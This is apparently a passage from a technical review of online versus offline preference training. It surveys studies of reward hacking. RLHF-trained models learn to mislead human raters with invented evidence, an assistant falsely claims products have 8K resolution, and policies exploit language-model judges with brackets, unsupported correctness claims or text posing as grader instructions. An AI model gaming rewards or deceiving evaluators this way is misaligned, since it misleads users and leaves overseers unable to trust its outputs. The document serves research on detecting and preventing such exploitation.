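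Tang and colleagues did find an online lead with shared labels, but they used the same loss in both arms and a synthetic gold judge. The RLHF arm here differs from offline DPO in both training algorithm and sampling, so it may not have made full use of its fresh samples. The study did not train offline DPO on the original pairs with PaLM 2-L's labels. Without that arm, we can tell from the human results that a strong judge was necessary for the lead, but not how much of the lead came from the judge alone.

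### Do simulated and human raters rank methods alike?

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so Dubois and colleagues built a simulator. To imitate a crowd of raters, it uses 13 combinations of prompt and model, drawing on GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older OpenAI model Davinci003. When it labels training data, it flips 25% of the verdicts to imitate human inconsistency.

AlpacaFarm fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 examples, then ran the full training and evaluation procedure twice, once with simulated raters and once with people. The raters compared each policy's responses with Davinci003's on 805 instructions.

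| Method | Simulated labels and raters | Human labels and raters |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | not tested |
| Best of 1,024 samples | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-$n$ answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| More supervised data (52,000 examples) | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers only | 36.6% | 37.9% |

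The rankings from simulated and human raters agreed closely. The rank correlation was 0.98 across all the systems, which included easy cases such as GPT-4 and a LLaMA model without fine-tuning, and 0.94 across the methods the researchers trained themselves. Within that smaller group, the rankings differed only on whether more supervised data helped. PPO's gain over the starting model was also nearly the same, at about 0.42 in log-odds with simulated raters and 0.43 with people.

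DPO tied with PPO in simulation but has no human score, so the study gives no human evidence on how online and offline preference training compare. The only offline preference method with a human score is fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which scored below the starting model and isn't competitive with PPO.

The agreement also applies only to methods, not to individual policies. In human comparisons with Davinci003, the best PPO policy from the simulated run won 43%, against 44% for the starting model. None of its 10-point gain under the simulated raters appeared with human raters. PPO trained on labels from a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt won 50% of the human comparisons. A team can therefore use a simulator to decide which training method to try, but it still needs people to evaluate the resulting policies.

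### When human raters are a proxy too

So far this report has treated human approval as true quality. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on tasks with known answers. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For question answering, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one trained on human judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest unit tests, because the raters tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

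Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten programming students judged the code, with ten minutes for each program. The raters didn't know which model had produced an answer, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
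|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple unit tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that both the starting model and the trained policy got wrong. When the policy was trained with the task-specific reward model, raters choosing between two possible answers were right less than half the time.

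The trained models learned to invent convincing evidence and to argue for wrong answers without contradicting themselves. Their programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a rater wrote but failed most of the full set. Raters spent as long or slightly longer on the trained models' answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the raters' errors. As a control, Wen and colleagues ran the same training with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and raters approved far fewer wrong answers than after training on the imperfect rewards. The problem therefore seems to come from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

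This study has no offline arm, so it doesn't show that online training misleads people more than DPO does on the same labels. But it shows how an online policy could lead in human ratings without giving better answers. Suppose two policies are each right half the time, and raters approve 70% of the right answers from either. Suppose they also approve 41% of the offline policy's wrong answers and 65% of the online policy's, which are the rates before and after training in the second row. Overall approval is then 55.5% for the offline policy and 67.5% for the online one, a 12-point lead with no difference in correctness.

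A team can measure how often raters approve wrong answers from each policy by including prompts with known answers in the human comparison. If the rate is much higher for the online policy, its lead with human raters on the other prompts is suspect too. Giving raters more time and access to sources should also help them catch wrong answers.

Raters may not be able to tell whether advice was good until they see how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers, using both PPO and DPO. In the main PPO experiment, ratings given at the end of the conversation rose during training, while the value of what the customers bought fell until it was worse than buying nothing. One trained assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on ratings given after the customer had seen the simulated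 outcome largely closed the gap between ratings and value, and a study with real users also favoured the assistants trained this way. Raters in an online–offline comparison could also score advice after learning how it turned out.

### Newer studies with both arms

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Guo and colleagues' test, in which people compared online and offline versions of the same method side by side. The closest is *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026), which used PPO and DPO as baselines for a new offline method. Two raters judged 200 items per task, and a further step resolved their disagreements. The raters compared each policy's outputs with those of the same strong language model.

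| Task | Starting model | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 58.2% | 64.7% | 67.9% | 3.2 points |
| Summarization | 55.9% | 60.5% | 63.7% | 3.2 points |

With 200 items, each lead has a margin of error of about 9 points, or somewhat less because the policies answered the same prompts, so the result is compatible with a small online lead or none. Both leads are about 0.14 in log-odds, which would give PPO a win rate of about 53.5% in a direct comparison with DPO. Reducing the margin of error to the size of that lead, 3.5 points above even, would take about 800 direct comparisons.

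Other recent comparisons rely on automatic scores. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), separate sweeps tune offline and online DPO for an open language model, with a Llama model and a Qwen model as the benchmark judges. *CroCo* (2026) used the same reward model to train a 9-billion-parameter model with each method, and offline DPO did better on Danish tasks. It improved on the baseline by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout. The researchers attribute this to online training amplifying the reward model's biases. But an online run that had hardly learned anything would also stay near the baseline. The reward model's own score for each policy would help distinguish these explanations.

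## Training against a language model's verdicts

Many of the newest experiments on exploitation train the policy with GRPO, using a language model's verdict directly as the reward. The judge reads each answer, often alongside a reference answer, and decides whether it is correct or how good it is. A hidden checker or a stronger model provides the gold score. An exact checker identifies the wrong answers that the judge accepted, which makes exploitation much easier to measure than in open-ended chat.

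Most of these studies have no offline arm, so they show how far online training can go wrong against a given judge, but not whether offline training against the same judge would have done better.

### A rising score and falling accuracy

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K math problems. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, received the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The policy also earned points for following a set format. As a control, the researchers replaced the judge's score with an exact check of the answer and kept the formatting points.

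Without regularization, the judge's score rose sharply while test accuracy peaked early. The responses accumulated extra brackets and new HTML tags. The table gives test accuracy after training; before training, the smaller policy solved 3.0% of the problems and the larger one 37.5%.

| Policy size | Regularization | Exact check as reward | Judge as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | None | 52.1% | 20.7% |
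| 0.5 billion | KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% |
| 0.5 billion | Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion | None | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| 1.5 billion | KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| 1.5 billion | Gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Training the larger policy against the judge without regularization made it far worse. The same training with an exact check nearly doubled its accuracy, so the damage came from the judge's errors. Compared with training against the exact check, training against the judge lowered accuracy by 71 points without regularization, 17 with a KL penalty and 8 with gradient regularization.

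Gradient regularization penalizes steepness instead of distance from the starting model. If $J(\theta)$ is the policy's average proxy reward, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert \nabla J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that a judge's errors are often narrow spikes. An extra bracket can raise the score a great deal without making the answer any more correct, and the penalty steers training away from places where the score changes that abruptly. To estimate the penalty's effect, the researchers compute the gradient, move the parameters slightly along it, compute the gradient again on the same responses, and divide the difference by the size of the move.

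The supporting theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, assumptions that fit text only loosely. The researchers warn that the method could favour a broad region where the judge is consistently wrong. Long answers might be such a region if the judge overrates all of them.

The evidence that both kinds of regularization reduced the damage is stronger than the evidence that one works better than the other. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the KL penalty for the math experiments, and they ran gradient regularization at a higher learning rate, which favored it. Only the smaller policy has results from several seeds. But the spread in the last column matters for any comparison with offline training, because an offline policy that solved 50% of the problems would lead one online arm by 48 points and trail another by 18.

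The same study compares GRPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, with an ordinary reward model as the proxy. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold judge and labelled the preference data. Across four starting models, GRPO's win rate against reference summaries was 0.5 to 16 points higher than DPO's. The researchers then periodically reset the KL penalty's reference to the current policy, much as Xu and colleagues let theirs follow the policy. This raised the online lead by 8 to 16 points with three of the models and left it about the same with the fourth. A similar change to DPO moved its results by less than 2 points. The comparison includes only gold win rates, so we can't calculate a surplus from it.

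### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge may have many flaws, and a policy trained against it won't necessarily find the worst one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the observation that GRPO can reinforce a bad response only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

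$N$ is the number of responses per training step, 256 in their runs. $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow a given pattern. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern as a correct answer. Exposure is therefore the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step at the start of training.

The study covered 14 patterns of empty or manipulative answers to math problems. Some were a single punctuation mark, random characters, or a phrase that announces reasoning and then stops. Others claimed that the answer was correct without giving one, or posed as instructions to the grader. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy rarely wrote any of them (19 cases in 174,760 responses), so the researchers planted the patterns during a short fine-tuning stage. Each appeared in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and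 the researchers rotated the shares so that they didn't depend on the judges' error rates. They then trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, with the judge as the only reward and a rule-based checker hidden from the policy. For each pattern, they tracked the share of test responses that used it, were wrong and got the judge's approval. They counted the pattern as exploited if that share rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations in a row.

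The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges in total. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure was the first to become much more common. The judge's error rate alone predicted the right pattern in 6 runs, and the starting frequency alone in 2.

Six further runs, each with only two planted patterns, show why both factors matter. In one run, 2.13% of the starting policy's responses claimed authority for an unstated answer, and the judge accepted such claims on 61% of problems. Another 0.59% asserted that a proof existed, and the judge accepted those on 90%. The exposures are $256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3$ and $256 \times 0.0059 \times 0.90 \approx 1.4$. The claim of authority took off first, at step 60, although the judge accepted the assertion of a proof more often. In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure took off first.

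A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted its safety as a reward. One judge was right 97.9% of the time on a balanced set, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The judge's base model was right 93.3% of the time, and the policy exploited it in only one run of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for its base model. A 35-billion-parameter model released in 2026 rejected nearly every other pattern but accepted the bracket on 85% of problems.

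All 12 cases of exploitation were on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues explain this through the way GRPO rescales rewards within a group of eight responses to the same prompt. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of the group, each accepted response gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts one response in a group of eight, that response gets a normalized reward of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of responses on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones, so an accepted exploit earned about 2.6 times as much on the hard ones. On easy problems, a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time does no better than an average response, so training does little to make it more common. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

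Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, counting the extra ones, the policy later began exploiting another pattern, and each time the judge accepted that pattern more readily than the first. The runs had no KL penalty, which presumably made exploitation easier. The three control runs without planted patterns, trained against the most vulnerable judge, showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

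### How often a fixed dataset would contain these patterns

These frequencies suggest that an offline policy would have almost nothing from which to learn the exploit, though nobody has tested this. In 50,000 pairs sampled from Lyu and colleagues' original policy, only about 11 of the 100,000 responses would follow any of the 14 patterns at the measured rate, and the judge might not approve all 11. An online policy that happens to write one of the patterns and gets a reward for it will write it more often, so the judge will reward it more often too.

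The control runs show that online training also avoids a rare exploit, at least for a while. The online and offline arms should differ only if the online run lasts long enough or starts from a model that already produces the exploit occasionally. If 2% of the starting model's responses contain the exploit, about 2,000 of the 50,000 pairs would include it. On a hard problem, the other response in such a pair is usually wrong and rejected, so an accepted exploit would often be labelled the winner, and offline training could learn it from those labels.

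The inference also doesn't cover flaws that reward common features such as length, which an offline policy would pick up too.

### A weak judge beside a strong one

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained models on tasks that have no answer key. In the first, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a plan for the best first experiment. The proxy judge was Haiku itself, and the gold judge was Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model that wrote a detailed critique and then a score out of 100. In the second, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with itself as the proxy judge and Claude Opus 4.1 as the gold judge. All reinforcement learning was online, with GRPO or a close variant.

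When the gold judge supplied the reward directly, its score for Haiku's plans rose by 18 points and its score for Qwen's stories by 39. Training against the proxy raised the score for plans by about 7 points, or 39% as much, and the score for stories by about 3 points, or 8% as much. Overoptimization began within a few hundred steps. Even these gains relied on the gold judge, which scored a checkpoint every 50 to 100 steps so that the researchers could keep the last one before the score fell.

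The gap between the proxy-trained and expert-trained policies may overstate how much training against the weak judge lowered quality. Opus provided both the training rewards and the final score for the expert-trained policy, so part of the 18-point gain could come from exploiting Opus. Ye and Benton saw mode collapse (responses becoming nearly identical) when they trained longer against the expert, and they stopped those runs early by hand. A third judge, or people, would have to score both policies to settle this. Ye and Benton also ran only one or two seeds per method.

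Retraining the proxy on fresh expert critiques during the run closed the gap. For Haiku, this recovered the whole gain with about a tenth of the expert's judgments. For Qwen, proxies trained only on the expert's numerical scores were overoptimized within 200 steps of every update, while proxies trained on the written critiques lasted much longer.

Another of their experiments, more relevant to offline training, restarted the Qwen policy from scratch against the proxy from each round of retraining. Near the starting policy, all the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well. After several hundred steps, the later proxies agreed better. Those from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but the proxy from the first round, which had seen only the starting policy's stories, did not. Offline training on pairs sampled from the starting policy would use such a judge only on the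 text where it is most reliable.

Ye and Benton also tested formulas for the change in gold score, similar to the earlier covariance formula. The formulas mostly predicted improvement, even while the expert's score was falling. One possible reason they give is that the formulas assume small steps, so they miss sudden collapses in quality, which can happen when the policy starts to write incoherent or very long text.

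### Does cautious offline training make later hacking worse?

Developers can also run DPO first and continue online. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a more cautious first stage makes the second less safe, even though a policy that stays near the starting model should write text more like the reward model's training data. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with DPO at three values of $\beta$, where a larger value holds the policy closer to the starting model. They then trained each version online against the average score of three small reward models, using GSM8K accuracy as the gold score.

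Their explanation has several steps. A high $\beta$ is supposed to reduce the policy's entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words). The policy then writes a narrow range of responses, the reward models disagree about them, and online training exploits the disagreement. The measurements only partly match this account:

| $\beta$ in DPO | Cumulative gap between proxy and accuracy | Entropy after DPO | Distance from the reward models' training data | Disagreement among reward models |
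|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 0.81–0.82 | about 0.175 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 0.81–0.82 | – | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 0.81–0.82 | about 0.163 | 2.09 |

Entropy was nearly the same in all three versions, and online training then changed it by less than 0.005, with a slight rise in the most cautious version. The responses at high $\beta$ were also nearer to the reward models' training data, although the paper concludes that they move away from it. Disagreement rose with $\beta$, but mostly between the first two versions, where the cumulative gap hardly changed. Between the last two, the gap more than tripled while disagreement rose by only 3%.

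The theory doesn't support the explanation either. The paper states that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but its proof derives the reverse. The quantity in the proof is actually the negative KL divergence from the starting model, so the proof shows only that a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to that model.

The cumulative gap also has problems. The researchers divide the proxy score and the accuracy by their own starting values, subtract the second from the first, and add up the positive parts over the run. In the version with the lowest $\beta$, this difference fell to about −3 million. A number of that size would arise if no answer in the first batch was correct. The formula would then divide by the constant that prevents division by zero, about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, and a later accuracy of 36% would become 3 million. A large negative difference would mean that accuracy had improved,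 the opposite of hacking. If the starting values did differ this much, the three cumulative gaps are not on a common scale.

Even if the measure were sound, the design couldn't isolate the effect of DPO. The KL penalty in the online stage also grew with $\beta$, so the three versions differed in both stages. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation with $p < 0.05$, but three unrelated values would fall in a given order by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that three values of $\beta$ are too few to establish the shape of the relationship. Their results justify testing the claim with the same online penalty for every version and several seeds.

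### The missing experiment

These studies don't include an offline policy trained on the same language-model judge. Math problems with integer answers would suit this experiment, because an exact checker could mark every response without being used to train any policy.

Three arms would start from the same model and use the same loss, the same judge and the same number of verdicts:

| Arm | Responses it trains on |
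|---|---|
| Offline | Samples from the starting model, judged once |
| Online | Fresh samples from the current policy |
| Replay | The online arm's saved responses and verdicts, in shuffled order |

The replay arm repeats Tang and colleagues' shuffled-log experiment with a judge whose errors the researchers can count exactly. IPO is a reasonable loss for all three arms because accept-or-reject verdicts give all-or-nothing labels, which DPO handles badly. A GRPO arm would connect the results to the studies above, but it should supplement the three arms rather than replace one, since it changes the loss as well as the sampling.

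Accept-or-reject verdicts produce many ties. If the judge accepts 20% of responses, only 32% of random pairs contain one accepted and one rejected response. Drawing eight responses per prompt and pairing an accepted one with a rejected one is better, because about 83% of prompts would then give a usable pair if the verdicts are independent. All arms should follow the same rule.

Proxy and gold scores would already share a scale here, because both are shares of responses:

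$$\text{accepted} - \text{correct} = \text{accepted but wrong} - \text{rejected but right}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of the online policy's answers and 40% of the offline policy's, while the checker finds 35% and 33% correct. The proxy lead is 20 points and the gold lead is 2, so the surplus is 18. The comparison should also report the share of answers that are wrong but accepted for each policy, because rejected correct answers lower the acceptance rate and can hide part of that share.

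The researchers should run the whole experiment from two starting models. The original model would rarely write the known patterns, so its runs would mostly show whether online training has a real lead when exploitation is unlikely. The other model would have two patterns planted at 1–2% each, so that all three arms could learn them. If only the online arm then exploits the judge, the exploit depends on the policy repeatedly sampling its own output. If the replay arm also exploits it, training on the judge's verdicts on those responses is enough, whatever their order. If the offline arm exploits it too, avoiding online training would not have protected the developer from exploitation of this judge.

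A comparison should report results for hard and easy problems separately and test each arm at several regularization strengths, because Ackermann and colleagues' online results depended heavily on regularization. Three seeds are too few for a binary outcome such as exploitation. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in 12 of 21 planted runs on hard problems. At that rate, three runs would all be free of it about 8% of the time, and five runs between 1% and 2% of the time.

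With three arms, two starting models, three strengths and five seeds, the experiment takes 90 runs. Lyu and colleagues' main runs averaged 4.8 hours on a single GPU, so the total would be about 430 GPU hours, less than twice what their study used. The offline and replay arms should take less time because they don't generate responses during training.
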